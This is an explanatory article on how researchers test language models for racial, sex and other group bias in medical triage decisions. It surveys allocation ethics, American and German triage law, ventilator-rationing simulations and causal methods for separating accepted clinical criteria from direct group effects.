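# Telling accepted triage criteria from group bias in language models' decisions

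## What it means for a model to favour one patient over another

Triage means deciding whom to treat first, or whom to treat at all, when there is not enough care for everyone. Emergency departments triage every patient who arrives. Many use the Emergency Severity Index, which *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* describes as a five-level system based on how acute a patient's condition is and how many tests and treatments the patient will probably need. Level 1 patients need resuscitation, and level 5 patients can wait. Triage for an intensive-care bed or a donor kidney is harsher, because the patient who comes second may get nothing.

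Researchers now test whether large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could make or support these decisions. The model receives a written description of one or more patients and returns a choice or a score. A doctor who gives the last bed to the patient more likely to survive favours that patient, and most people would call that good medicine. A model can also be said to favour one group when its answers differ between Black and white patients, or between women and men.

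*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reported that GPT-4o's choices implied different values for lives in different countries. *LLM Exchange Rates Updated* (arctotherium, 2025) extended the method to race, sex and immigration status. In medicine, Omar and colleagues ran 1,000 emergency cases through nine models, presenting each case with 32 different social descriptions of the patient. The recommended care changed with the description while the clinical facts stayed the same, according to the summary in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*.

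### Choosing, ranking and scoring

The simplest way to ask whether a model favours one patient over another is to have it choose between two. In *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model*, Gandhi and Balas (2026) described a scarce resource, such as an early appointment at a specialty clinic, and two candidates for it, Patient A and Patient B. They told the model that both had the same clinical need, prognosis and expected benefit, and required it to name one. In this forced choice, the model could not answer "equal", propose drawing lots or decline. People often hesitate over such questions, but Fetzer (2026), in *Who gets the kidney?*, describes a study led by Penn State researchers in which chatbots showed little indecision when asked who should receive a single donor kidney.

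Ranking all the patients in a waiting room is harder, because a model's answers shift with the length of the list and the order of the names on it. Patients can instead be compared two at a time and the results combined, which takes 190 comparisons for 20 patients. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) studied how consistent such comparisons are with one another. A model may put patient 1 ahead of patient 2, 2 ahead of 3, and 3 ahead of 1, and no ranking can match all three answers. They measure this problem with a coefficient that equals 1 when there are no such circles and 0 when there are as many as possible. Five patients allow at most five circles, so a single circle gives 0.8. Pokharel and colleagues point out that the coefficient does not measure fairness, since a model that was biased in a perfectly consistent way would score 1.

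In a scoring task, the model rates one patient at a time. Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, had five models assign an Emergency Severity Index level to written emergency cases, which is close to what a triage nurse does. A gap between groups appears as a difference in scores. In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, for example, Claude 3 Sonnet gave an average level of 2.71 when the patients were Black men and 3.10 when they were Asian men, and a lower number means a more urgent case.

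*Same Facts, Different Updates* (Gibson, Crosse and colleagues, 2026) used a hybrid method, in which models divided a probability between two patients. One patient had an 85% chance of successful treatment, and the other had an 82.5% chance in one version. Success would give either patient about 20 quality-adjusted life years (years of life weighted by health), so the expected benefits were about 17 and 16.5. A divided probability can show a slight preference that an answer of "A" alone would hide.

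The direction of a model's apparent bias can depend on which of these formats is used. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) compared them on requests for financial help rather than on patients, using names to signal race. Across 14 models, requests under Asian names scored 0.05 points higher than requests under white names on a five-point scale, but ranked 0.067 places lower when the models compared requests side by side. Both differences are tiny, and Asian claimants are the only group for whom both are statistically distinguishable from zero.

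### Two patients and one bed

Suppose a hospital has one free intensive-care bed and two 55-year-old patients with severe pneumonia, Ms Reed and Ms Lane. Reed is Black and Lane is white. The hospital tests a language model on this pair and many similar pairs, each with one Black and one white patient, and the Black patient gets the bed in 60% of the answers. This gap between groups could have arisen in five different ways.

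The patients may differ in something that ought to count. If Reed has a 70% chance of surviving with the bed and Lane has a 50% chance, a model that goes by survival picks Reed, and race plays no part. Chance of survival is an *accepted criterion*, a feature that mainstream triage guidance allows to affect priority. Race, sex and nationality are *group attributes*, which no mainstream framework accepts as reasons in themselves. Age and dependent children sit in between, as disputed criteria. If the Black patients in the hospital's test set happened to have better prospects, the 60% might be exactly right. *Fairness in Healthcare Processes* (2026) states that in emergency care, differences between groups in waiting time or care should reflect only differences in clinical need. A 50–50 split therefore proves little either, since equal rates could hide a penalty against the Black patients if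 they had much better prospects.

In a second version of the case, there are no survival estimates, but Lane's file includes the fact that she lives in a homeless shelter. The model gives Reed the bed because it treats the shelter as a sign of a poor recovery. It is using her address as a *proxy*, a detail used to estimate something else. Proxies can be accurate, useless or badly misleading. Young and Matthews recall a well-known case from before language models, in which a widely used healthcare algorithm measured illness by the cost of a patient's past care and so underestimated how sick Black patients were.

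A group label can serve as a proxy for a clinical fact. *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (Wong, 2026) gave three models the same symptoms (persistent headache, blurred vision, morning nausea and visual disturbances) and varied only the patient's stated age and gender. The models gave young women a different likely diagnosis and, with it, less urgent care. This is hard to judge because some diseases are more common in one sex, and a doctor who ignored that would be a worse doctor. The dispute is then over whether the inference is correct, and whether it justifies making the patient wait when the alternative diagnosis is dangerous.

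A *direct group effect* occurs when changing only the group attribute changes the choice, with every accepted criterion held fixed. Researchers can look for one with a *counterfactual swap*, running the case again with Reed as the white patient and Lane as the Black one to see whether the model gives the bed to the same person or to the patient of the same race as before. *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (2026) applies this principle in a simulated disaster, where patients competing for scarce hospital beds come in matched pairs, identical in severity and story apart from one demographic attribute. With enough repetitions to rule out chance, any difference in outcome must start with that attribute. The test does not show how the attribute affected the choice, because the label may have led the model to infer some clinical fact that the story left out.

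Gandhi and Balas left less room for such inferences by stating that need, prognosis and benefit were equal. Their model, OpenAI's gpt-5-chat-latest, still chose Black patients over white ones more often than not, which is about as clear a sign as the format allows that a model is responding to the group itself. Stating equality does not rule out every inference, however. The model penalised patients with high-status jobs in all seven of the study's scenarios, most heavily when the resource was a financial support package. Gandhi and Balas suggest that it may have inferred from the job that the patient did not need the money.

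*Unequal application* is harder to spot. The model uses an accepted criterion but scores or weights it differently depending on the patient's group. Suppose Reed and Lane both have a 50% chance of survival, and the model picks each of them half the time. If Lane's chance rises to 70%, the model picks her in 90% of runs, but if Reed's rises to 70% instead, it picks Reed in only 75%. A test that uses only medically equal patients would not detect this bias, because it appears only when the patients differ medically.

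In the scoring format, the same fault appears when a model assigns different levels of urgency to the same symptoms. Young and Matthews took 9,346 emergency cases, changed the patient's gender and first name, and compared the levels assigned to each pair. The levels differed in 9.9% of pairs for the most consistent of the five models and in 43.8% for the least consistent. But those figures count changes in either direction, and the least consistent model gave women and men the less urgent level almost equally often. A high rate of change may therefore indicate inconsistency more than favouritism towards one sex.

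Finally, the gap may come from the order in which the question lists the patients. If a model always picks the patient listed first, and the Black patient is listed first in 60% of the hospital's pairs, the Black patient gets the bed 60% of the time even though race plays no part in the choice. *Decision-Architecture Dependence and Patient-Gender-Conditioned Allocation* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found a very similar effect when three models assigned nurses to home visits. Each question offered two equally qualified nurses, a man and a woman. On 16 tasks that involved no intimate care, the models gave both nurses identical suitability scores in 285 of 288 answers. When they had to choose one, they chose Candidate A all 288 times, so the man got the job in all 144 answers where he was Candidate A and in none of the 144 where he was Candidate B. If the man had always been listed first,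 the models would have appeared to discriminate against women every time.

Li and colleagues avoided that mistake by running every question in both orders. A tendency to pick an option because of its place or label is called a *position effect*. They could not tell which feature of the question was responsible for it, since Candidate A also came first in the instructions and in the sample answer. Format can matter in other ways too. Gibson and colleagues added one sentence of social information to a case and recorded how far the model's probabilities moved. In 16 of 32 comparisons, the shift differed measurably depending on whether the model's earlier answer was included in its context.

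Several of these can operate at once. In Gandhi and Balas's data, race and position both had large effects, and working out how they combine takes some arithmetic.

### Choice rates, odds and odds ratios

A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words and usually draws from them at random, so the same prompt can give the bed to Reed on one run and to Lane on the next. Researchers therefore repeat the question and report a *choice rate*, the share of answers in which a given patient is chosen. Gandhi and Balas asked the same question 30 times in each of their seven scenarios. The answer never changed in four scenarios, and in the other three the most common answer appeared in 76.7% to 90% of runs.

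A choice rate has a margin of error. If the model chooses Reed in 60 of 100 runs, the underlying rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 50% to 70%. With 600 of 1,000 runs, the range shrinks to between 57% and 63%. More runs on the same two patients don't show whether the result holds for other patients, so the experimenter needs more cases to test that. The rate also depends on which answers are counted. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard*, which ranks people, companies and countries by models' forced choices, drops refusals and unreadable answers, so its figures describe only the comparisons in which the model gave a readable choice.

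*Percentage points* measure the difference between two choice rates. A rise from 50% to 60% is 10 percentage points, but a 20% increase over the starting rate.

Many studies report *odds* instead. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. A 50% chance is odds of 1, a 75% chance is odds of 3 (three wins for each loss), and a 90% chance is odds of 9. To go back, divide the odds by the odds plus one: 3 ÷ 4 = 75%. An *odds ratio* is the number by which some change multiplies the odds. If making a patient Black rather than white has an odds ratio of 3, it turns a 50% chance of getting the bed into 75%. The same odds ratio has a smaller effect, in points, on a choice that was already lopsided:

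| Choice rate before | Odds before | Odds after (× 3) | Choice rate after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.33 | 25% | +15 points |
| 50% | 1 | 3 | 75% | +25 points |
| 90% | 9 | 27 | 96.4% | +6.4 points |

*Log-odds* are the natural logarithm of the odds. They turn multiplication into addition. Even odds become 0, an odds ratio of 3 adds 1.10 whatever the patient's starting odds, and an odds ratio of one third subtracts 1.10, so the two cancel. Logistic regression, the usual method for analysing choices of this kind, estimates one such addition for each attribute. Odds ratios below 1 are easy to underrate. Gandhi and Balas give 0.064 for a high-status job compared with hourly service work, which is as large an effect as an odds ratio of nearly 16 in the other direction.

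Gandhi and Balas's result for race shows how different an effect can look in odds ratios and in percentage points. Black patients had an odds ratio of 8.07 relative to white patients. Starting from an even chance, that would mean an 89% choice rate, a rise of 39 points, but Gandhi and Balas report a rise of 16.3 points. Both the odds ratio and the reported rise are correct. The rise is smaller than 39 points because of the position effect, with their model picking Patient A in 76.6% of all comparisons.

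Suppose a model, given two identical white patients, picks the first-listed one at odds of 16 to 1, and that being Black multiplies a patient's odds by 8. If Reed, the Black patient, is listed first, her odds are 16 × 8 = 128, and she gets the bed 99% of the time. Without the effect of race she would get it 94% of the time, so race adds only 5 points. If she is listed second, her odds are 8 ÷ 16 = 0.5, and she gets the bed 33% of the time, up from 6%. Averaged over the two orders, her choice rate is 66%, about 16 points above an even split. Race strongly affects this model's choices, but position affects them more, which limits how much race can change the outcome.

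When listing order decides every choice, the odds ratio for being listed as Candidate A is infinite, and ordinary regression cannot produce a usable estimate. This happened in the nursing study by Li and colleagues, where the man won every time as Candidate A and never as Candidate B.

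## Which allocation criteria ethics and law accept, and which they dispute

If a model gives the bed to the Black patient 60% of the time, that is evidence of bias only if no legitimate criterion explains it. Ethicists disagree about which criteria are legitimate, but the list of candidates is fairly short. Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009), in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, reduce it to eight principles. They also reject the idea that doctors can avoid the dispute by relying on "medical need" alone. Tests can show how likely a transplant is to work, but someone still has to decide whether a better chance of success should give a patient priority.

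### Eight principles

A lottery gives everyone an equal chance, requires little knowledge of the patients and is hard to corrupt. But it ignores differences between patients. Persad and colleagues point out that someone who stands to gain four months would have the same chance as someone who stands to gain 40 years. They would use a lottery only to choose between patients who are roughly equal.

First come, first served is disputed. The American Thoracic Society, a professional body for lung and intensive-care specialists, defended it for intensive-care beds as a natural lottery. It also spares doctors from taking a ventilator away from one patient to give it to another. Persad and colleagues reject it because people do not arrive at random. Those who have money and information and can easily get away from work or children reach the front of the queue sooner.

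Emergency rooms treat the sickest first, and transplant systems have given great weight to the same principle for hearts and livers. A person about to die cannot wait, while a healthier one may still get help later. When organs are permanently scarce, though, the healthier patient may never get one. A liver given to an acutely ill patient today is unavailable to a patient with slowly progressing disease, who may be just as ill in a year. Treating the sickest first also takes no account of whether the treatment will work. Persad and colleagues therefore exclude this principle where scarcity is lasting. Urgency is a much better reason for deciding the order of treatment than for deciding who gets a scarce organ. These objections largely don't apply to emergency departments, where nearly everyone is eventually treated and the question is who can safely wait.

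Putting the youngest first helps those who have lived the least. Applied strictly, it would rank a two-month-old above a 20-year-old, which most people think is wrong. It also does not account for whether the patient will benefit.

Saving the most lives hardly needs a defence if the choice is between five people and one. The objection is that other things are rarely equal, since some of those people have lived much longer than others and some have much longer to gain. Choosing by prognosis, which for Persad and colleagues mainly means saving the most years of life, takes the second point into account but not the first. It is indifferent between giving ten more years to someone who has had 20 and giving them to someone who has had 70. ("Prognosis" is a slippery word in this literature. It can mean the chance of surviving the present illness or the number of years a survivor can expect, and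 the two have very different standing in law.)

The last two principles concern usefulness. Instrumental value gives priority to people who will save others, such as workers making influenza vaccine in a pandemic. Reciprocity rewards people for what they have already done, such as donating an organ. Both invite lobbying over whose work matters, and checking who deserves a reward can mean prying into people's lives. Persad and colleagues note that funeral directors might be essential in an influenza pandemic but not in a shortage of intensive-care beds. They accept instrumental value only in some public health emergencies, and reciprocity only for irreplaceable people who have suffered serious losses.

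The proposed *complete lives system* combines youngest-first, prognosis, saving the most lives and lottery, and adds instrumental value in emergencies. It gives the highest priority to people aged about 15 to 40. It assigns these criteria no fixed weights, so two models could rank the same patients differently and both comply.

### Lives or years of life

Suppose a hospital can save either one 20-year-old, who would live another 60 years, or three 70-year-olds, who would live another ten years each. Treating the 70-year-olds would save more lives, but treating the 20-year-old would save 60 years of life instead of 30. Persad and colleagues call the right answer unclear and want an allocation system to consider both lives and years.

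Before and during the COVID-19 pandemic, American states differed in the aims of their *crisis standards of care*, the plans for rationing when hospitals run short of resources. *Investigating Ethical Tradeoffs in Crisis Standards of Care* (Herington, Shand and colleagues, 2024) describes two of them. New York's ventilator guidelines aimed to get as many patients as possible out of hospital alive. Colorado's aimed to save life-years, so they also gave lower priority to patients with other serious illnesses. One argument for New York's aim is that counting life-years may bring in group differences, because life expectancy differs between the sexes and between racial groups.

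### Age

A doctor may use age just as a predictor of survival. In Herington and colleagues' study of ventilated patients, 93% of those under 25 left hospital alive, compared with 50% of those over 85. Age is then a proxy for the chance of survival, which is an accepted criterion, and a doctor with a better predictor would not need to consider age.

It is harder to decide whether age should count when two patients are equally likely to survive. The *fair-innings argument* holds that everyone is entitled to a reasonable span of life, perhaps 70 years, and that anything beyond it is a bonus. Someone who dies at 30, unlike someone who dies at 80, has lost part of that span. The *life-cycle argument* holds that everyone should have the chance to live through youth, middle age and old age. Persad and colleagues use a version of it to rank adolescents above infants, because adolescents have plans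 that need a whole life to fulfil and have already received years of care and education that an early death would waste.

Egalitarians reply that an 80-year-old's life is the only one she has, and she may want to keep it as much as anyone. The philosopher John Harris set out the fair-innings argument in the 1980s and also gave this reply. On this view, the younger patient has no stronger claim, and a lottery is the fair way to choose.

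Persad and colleagues distinguish preferring the young from discrimination by race or sex. People generally keep the same race and sex for life, but everyone who is 65 was once 25, so a rule that favours 25-year-olds can favour each person in turn. The argument works best for a rule that stays in force for a lifetime. A 65-year-old in 2020 had never had priority for a scarce pandemic ventilator at 25, and would lose out to younger patients under a rule that had only just been introduced.

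### Dependents and caregivers

When a parent of young children dies, the children suffer too. If harm to others matters, it is hard to see why this harm should not count. Committees in Seattle followed this reasoning in the 1960s when they allocated the first dialysis machines, considering dependents and "social worth" along with prognosis. They favoured parents and churchgoers, and critics complained that a solitary nonconformist like Henry David Thoreau would have had no chance of getting treatment.

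That history explains much of the resistance. Giving parents priority disadvantages childless people, including those who wanted children and could not have them. It also requires someone to judge which relationships count. Persad and colleagues call Seattle's preference for carers and wage earners inappropriate, although their principle of instrumental value would favour someone whose survival other lives clearly depend on. Few parents would qualify, since children would usually survive their parents' deaths.

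Arizona's 2020 crisis standards still let hospitals favour single caretakers of children or dependent adults, among others, when patients otherwise had equal priority. Experiments on language models vary both age and dependents, and it is hard to call a preference on either a bias without taking a side in these disputes.

### Disability and quality-adjusted life years

The health weights in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) can count against disabled patients. Persad and colleagues cite a British scale that gave a year with moderately impaired mobility a weight of 0.85. On that scale, a patient with that impairment and ten years to live counts for 8.5 QALYs and ranks below a patient in perfect health with nine years to live.

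Without the weights, a treatment that restored someone's ability to walk would score nothing unless it also lengthened life. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) uses the measure to judge which treatments are worth funding, but using it to choose between two patients is disputed. A wheelchair user may value another year as much as anyone else does, yet the measure counts that year for less. Harris called this double jeopardy, since the person first suffers the disability and then loses the treatment because of it. Persad and colleagues add that the measure treats QALYs equally, although equal treatment is owed to people. Under the measure, small gains for many people can outweigh saving a life.

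Disability can still affect triage indirectly. Under most frameworks, clinicians may consider that a lung condition lowers a patient's chance of surviving on a ventilator, but they should not assume a lower chance just because the patient is disabled.

### American civil-rights law

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids hospitals that receive federal money to discriminate by race, colour or national origin. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act extends similar protection to sex. Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973 and the Americans with Disabilities Act are the main statutes protecting disabled patients. Age has weaker protection, because the Age Discrimination Act of 1975 lets a programme consider age where its normal operation requires this, and exempts age rules enacted by a legislature. Herington and colleagues call the legal status of age-based triage uncertain.

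Some states changed their triage plans under these laws during the pandemic. In April 2020, after a complaint to the civil-rights office of the US health department, Alabama dropped an older plan that had allowed hospitals to deny ventilators to people with severe intellectual disabilities. Utah revised its standards that August and removed long-term life expectancy as a factor. A 2024 department rule went further on QALYs, barring recipients of department funds from denying treatment on the basis of measures that discount the value of extending a disabled person's life.

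The safest criterion an American hospital could use was a patient's chance of surviving the present illness, assessed individually. Considering how long the patient might live after surviving it was legally risky, even though Colorado and many ethicists thought this relevant.

### The German rulings

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court came to a similar view after people with severe disabilities complained during the pandemic that no law protected them if intensive-care beds ran out. *The legislator must take effective measures* (2021) summarises the ruling in their favour. Doctors had been relying on professional recommendations that treated frailty and other serious illnesses as signs of poor prospects but explicitly forbade ranking patients by disability. The court still saw a danger that doctors would group disability with those illnesses, or assume out of habit that disabled patients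 recover badly.

In *Risks of disadvantages for persons with disabilities in triage situations* (2021), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ordered lawmakers to act and held that only a patient's short-term likelihood of surviving the acute episode should count. It also held that human dignity forbids weighing one life against another, but that lawmakers may still set criteria for who gets a scarce bed. The headnotes extend the ban on disability discrimination to indirect discrimination, including neutral-looking rules that put disabled people at a disadvantage.

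Germany's parliament added section 5c to the Infection Protection Act in December 2022. Hospitals could allocate beds only by current and short-term probability of survival, and could not count disability, age or frailty. Two experienced doctors had to agree. Once a patient had a bed, hospitals could not reassign it to a patient with better chances. New York, Maryland and Colorado allow such reallocation after a trial period on the ventilator.

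A group of doctors challenged Section 5c, and in a decision published on November 4, 2025, the court declared it void from the beginning. According to Library of Congress' *Germany* (2025), the rule interfered with doctors' occupational freedom, and the federal parliament had no power to pass it because the matter belongs to the states. Two of the eight judges dissented. The court did not decide whether the criteria themselves were acceptable, and the 2021 duty to protect disabled patients still applies.

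That left Germany with a duty to legislate but no statute. The medical chamber Ärztekammer Bremen, which had opposed the ban on reallocating beds, welcomed the decision in *Ärztliche Therapiefreiheit hat einen hohen Stellenwert* (2025). According to the Gesundheitsministerkonferenz's *Öffentliche Ergebnisniederschrift* (2026), the state health ministers agreed in June 2026 that a new law was necessary and commissioned a legal opinion on whether the states could pass it themselves.

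Disability organisations want that law to be stricter than section 5c. The German Disability Council's April 2026 paper, *Positionspapier des Deutschen Behindertenrats zur Umsetzung der Triage-Beschlüsse des Bundesverfassungsgerichts*, would use survival chances only to decide whether a patient has a real prospect of surviving intensive care. If two patients both do, doctors should not compare a 70% chance with a 50% one, because the Council fears that prejudice would influence the comparison. The paper offers no other way to choose between them. If doctors used a lottery, fewer patients would survive whenever the estimates are at all accurate. Chance of survival is the least controversial criterion in triage, but using it to rank patients has serious critics.

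### Should disadvantage earn priority?

Poor patients often arrive at hospital with more chronic illness, some of it the result of bad housing, dangerous work or years of inadequate care. A triage score that deducts points for chronic illness disadvantages them again. Supporters of correction want to offset this by giving such patients some extra priority.

Defenders of strict clinical neutrality reply that a doctor with one free bed should consider only the patients' medical condition. They argue that the doctor cannot undo decades of inequality at the bedside, and that trying to do so may lose a patient who would have lived. Persad and colleagues take a middle position. Their system values the education and care that adolescents have received, but measures it by what each was *entitled* to receive, so a poor adolescent ranks equally with a rich one. Past injustice therefore neither lowers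 nor raises a person's priority.

Hospitals that correct for social disadvantage usually rely on patients' addresses. The Area Deprivation Index ranks American neighbourhoods by income, education, employment and housing. A hospital can improve the triage scores of patients from the most deprived areas or give them better odds in a lottery. The University of Pittsburgh's medical centre used such a lottery for the drug remdesivir in 2020. If the ordinary chance were 40% and the hospital multiplied it by 1.25, a patient from a deprived area would have a 50% chance. The size of the multiplier is a moral choice. Ranking by neighbourhood also misclassifies some patients, because poor families in rich areas get no help and rich families in poor areas do.

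Using race itself is different from using an address. In December 2021, New York's health department told doctors who were rationing COVID-19 treatments to count non-white race or Hispanic ethnicity as a risk factor, citing longstanding inequities. In January 2022, amid legal threats, Utah and Minnesota dropped scoring systems that gave points for race. A counterfactual swap that changes a patient's race but not their address would change the result under a race-based rule, but not under an address-based rule, which treats Black and white neighbours alike. Critics of the index answer that officials may choose it because it tracks race, in which case their motive deserves scrutiny too.

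The case for correction therefore does little to justify the preference Gandhi and Balas found for Black patients over clinically equal white patients. The model may have been using race to estimate disadvantage, but Utah and Minnesota abandoned that practice.

### What different rules do to the same patients

Herington and colleagues tested several of these rules on 3,707 hospital admissions of adults who needed a ventilator in and around Rochester, New York, between April 2020 and May 2021. No shortage had occurred, so the records showed which patients survived when given a ventilator. In the main simulation, the researchers paired patients at random, gave each pair one ventilator, used a rule to choose who got it, and assumed that the other patient died. They repeated this 1,000 times and compared each rule with a lottery.

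Most of the rules used the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), a score from 0 to 24 that rises as more of a patient's organs fail. "Pure SOFA" ranked patients by score. New York's rule sorted them into three broad tiers and drew lots within each tier. Colorado's rule combined SOFA bands with points for other illnesses. Under the age rule, patients in a younger ten-year band had priority. The table shows each rule's gains over a lottery per 1,000 patients. In the last three columns, the gains are per 1,000 patients in each group.

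| Rule | Life-years saved | Lives saved, all patients | Black patients | Hispanic patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age bands | 3,408 | 28.7 | 99.9 | 143.4 | 4.3 |
| Pure SOFA | 839 | 16.7 | 40.8 | 46.3 | 12.5 |
| Colorado | 999 | 14.7 | 41.3 | 48.3 | 9.2 |
| New York | 416 | 13.2 | 16.5 | 9.9 | 13.6 |

A further rule, which combined SOFA with severe illnesses and used age to break ties, saved 18 lives and 1,454 life-years. Herington and colleagues conclude that the supposed conflict between saving lives and saving life-years did not appear, which is nearly right. The age rule saved the most of both and New York's rule the fewest, but SOFA alone saved two more lives than Colorado's rule and 160 fewer life-years.

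New York's rule did poorly largely because its tiers were too wide. About 86% of patients fell into the top tier, so most pairs of patients were tied and had to be settled by lottery. The choice of rule also mattered less when ventilators were less scarce. With nine ventilators for every ten patients, the age rule's advantage over a lottery shrank from 28.7 lives to 5.6.

None of these rules used race, but under the age rule 59.7% of Black patients, 64.7% of Hispanic patients and 46.6% of white patients received ventilators. The white patients were older, averaging 64, compared with 56 for Black patients and 53 for Hispanic patients. Someone who saw only the totals might have concluded that the rule was biased against white people. Whether the gap is acceptable depends on whether age is an acceptable criterion, which statistics can't settle.

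Herington and colleagues argue that insisting on equal results here would be *levelling down*, making some people worse off without making anyone much better off. Their argument best fits the comparison between New York's rule and pure SOFA. Switching to pure SOFA saves 24 more Black patients and 36 more Hispanic patients per 1,000 of each group, and about one fewer white patient per 1,000. With the age rule, the loss is about nine white patients per 1,000, which is harder to dismiss.

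The numbers come from one hospital system, and earlier simulations with other patients had found racial disparities that disadvantaged Black patients. Herington and colleagues suspect that the mix of people who used their hospitals explains the difference, so the same rule may well favour different groups in different cities. They left out reallocation, which could considerably change the number of lives saved.

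### Accepted, disputed and excluded features

| Feature | Status | Who accepts it | Who rejects or limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | Accepted for the order of treatment | Emergency departments | Persad and colleagues, where scarcity is lasting |
| Chance of surviving the present illness | Accepted | New York's guidelines; Federal Constitutional Court | Deutscher Behindertenrat, for comparing patients who could all survive |
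| Lottery between near-equals | Accepted | Persad and colleagues; New York and Colorado | Persad and colleagues, as the only rule |
| Years of life after recovery | Disputed | Persad and colleagues; Colorado | Deutscher Behindertenrat; Utah since August 2020 |
| Age as a reason in itself | Disputed | Persad and colleagues; fair-innings theorists | Egalitarians; Germany's former section 5c |
| Dependents | Disputed | Arizona in 2020, between otherwise level patients | Persad and colleagues, in the form Seattle used |
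| Order of arrival | Disputed | American Thoracic Society | Persad and colleagues |
| Usefulness in an emergency | Disputed | Persad and colleagues, in some emergencies | Germany's former section 5c |
| Quality of life, as in QALYs | Disputed | NICE, for funding decisions | Deutscher Behindertenrat; the 2024 US rule, where the measure discounts disabled lives |
| Neighbourhood deprivation | Disputed | University of Pittsburgh's medical centre | Defenders of clinical neutrality |
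| Disability in itself | Excluded | Alabama's older plan, given up in April 2020, for severe intellectual disability | Federal Constitutional Court; section 504 |
| Race, sex or national origin in itself | Excluded | No framework described here; New York in 2021 used race as a risk factor | Title VI; section 1557 |
| Wealth or social worth | Excluded | Seattle's committees in the 1960s, for social worth | Persad and colleagues |

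## How causal and statistical theory separates a criterion's effect from a group's

After a hospital decides which features may count, it still has to work out how much of a gap between groups those features explain. It can use causal theory to do this, by tracing each way a patient's race could affect who gets a bed.

### Routes from group to decision

The routes that link race to a triage decision can be drawn as arrows from causes to effects. One arrow runs from race to the accepted criteria, because bad housing or poor earlier care can damage a patient's lungs and lower the chance of survival. Another runs from those criteria to the decision. A separate route runs through proxies such as an address, and an arrow may also run straight from race to the decision. Groups can also differ in ways that race did not cause. If a hospital happens to be next to a mostly white retirement community,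 its white patients will be older. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, call the part of a gap that comes from such differences *spurious*, and the part that passes through intermediate features *indirect*.

Write G for the patient's group (b for Black, w for white), C for the accepted criteria, and D = 1 if the patient gets the bed. The *total gap* is the difference between the two groups' choice rates:

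total gap = Pr(D = 1 | G = b) − Pr(D = 1 | G = w)

Splitting it up takes an imaginary patient. D(b, C(w)) is the decision about a patient listed as Black whose clinical criteria are what they would have been for a white patient. The two main parts are then:

direct group effect = Pr(D(b, C(w)) = 1) − Pr(D(w, C(w)) = 1)

effect through accepted criteria = Pr(D(b, C(b)) = 1) − Pr(D(b, C(w)) = 1)

They add up to the total gap if there are no proxies and no spurious differences.

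Suppose a model gives a bed to 80% of patients with good prospects and 20% of those with poor prospects. If 60% of white patients and 40% of Black patients have good prospects, white patients get beds 56% of the time and Black patients 44%. The total gap is −12 points, all of which comes from the difference in prospects. Now suppose the model also lowers every Black patient's chance by ten points, to 70% for those with good prospects and 10% for those with poor prospects. Black patients' overall rate drops to 34%. The total gap is now −22 points, of which −10 is the direct effect of race and −12 comes from the difference in prospects.

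The direct effect matches an old legal test. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013) quotes an American appeals court that said the central question in an employment-discrimination case was whether the employer would have acted the same way towards someone of a different race with everything else unchanged. This is a strange question to ask about a person, because if Ms Reed had been white from birth, she might have grown up somewhere else and had different lungs. *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (2020) points out that nobody can intervene on race as such, so its "total effect" is not fully coherent.

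Language models are easier to study in this respect, because a counterfactual swap can change "Black" to "white" and leave every other word alone. The swap measures only the effect of that word, though, and a name or home language that suggests the same race may have a different effect.

An average direct effect of zero can also hide opposite effects in different groups. Plečko and Bareinboim describe a hypothetical start-up where young women are 20 percentage points less likely to get a job than young men, and older men are 20 percentage points less likely than older women. With equal numbers of younger and older applicants, the average effect of gender is zero, even though the company discriminates in every decision. A triage model that favoured women at 30 and men at 70 could pass a test of the average effect in the same way, so the effect needs checking within age groups too.

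### Permitted pathways

Someone has to decide which causal routes from group membership to a decision are acceptable. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, call a feature a *resolving variable* if group membership influences it in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. Their standard example is admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s. Women had a lower overall admission rate than men, but they had applied to more competitive departments, and after adjustment for department their rate was slightly higher. Department choice is a resolving variable only if we accept that the university may treat applicants to different departments differently.

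Kilbertus and colleagues describe two starting points. A sceptic suspects every route from race to the decision unless it passes through a resolving variable. An analyst with what they call the benevolent viewpoint accepts every route unless it passes through a proxy. The two disagree about features that nobody has classified as resolving variables or proxies. If a model gives the bed to Reed because Lane has smoked for 30 years, the sceptic wants a reason for counting smoking, while the benevolent analyst wants a reason for excluding it. Most of the disputed criteria in triage are unclassified in this way.

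Deleting race from the file blocks only its direct influence on the decision. Young and Matthews cite work by Zhang in which proxies in clinical text still triggered bias in emergency triage after explicit demographic details were removed.

American discrimination law has a similar idea in *business necessity*, which lets an employer use a feature that correlates with race if it is relevant to the job. Plečko and Bareinboim turn this into a procedure. The analyst lists the permitted features, measures how much of the gap between groups runs along each causal route, and counts as discriminatory any part that doesn't run through a permitted feature. In *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023), permitting no routes gave the most equal rates between groups, but also the predictions whose meaning differed most from one group to the other.

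Health researchers usually call an accepted criterion "allowable". Jackson (2019), in *Meaningful causal decompositions in health equity research*, starts from the US Institute of Medicine's definition of a healthcare disparity as a difference in services that does not come from patients' needs or preferences. He argues that what is allowable depends on the purpose. If a regulator compares clinics without adjusting for their patients' existing illnesses, clinics have a reason to avoid complicated patients. But researchers studying why Black patients fare worse might not treat those illnesses as allowable, because good care could have responded to them.

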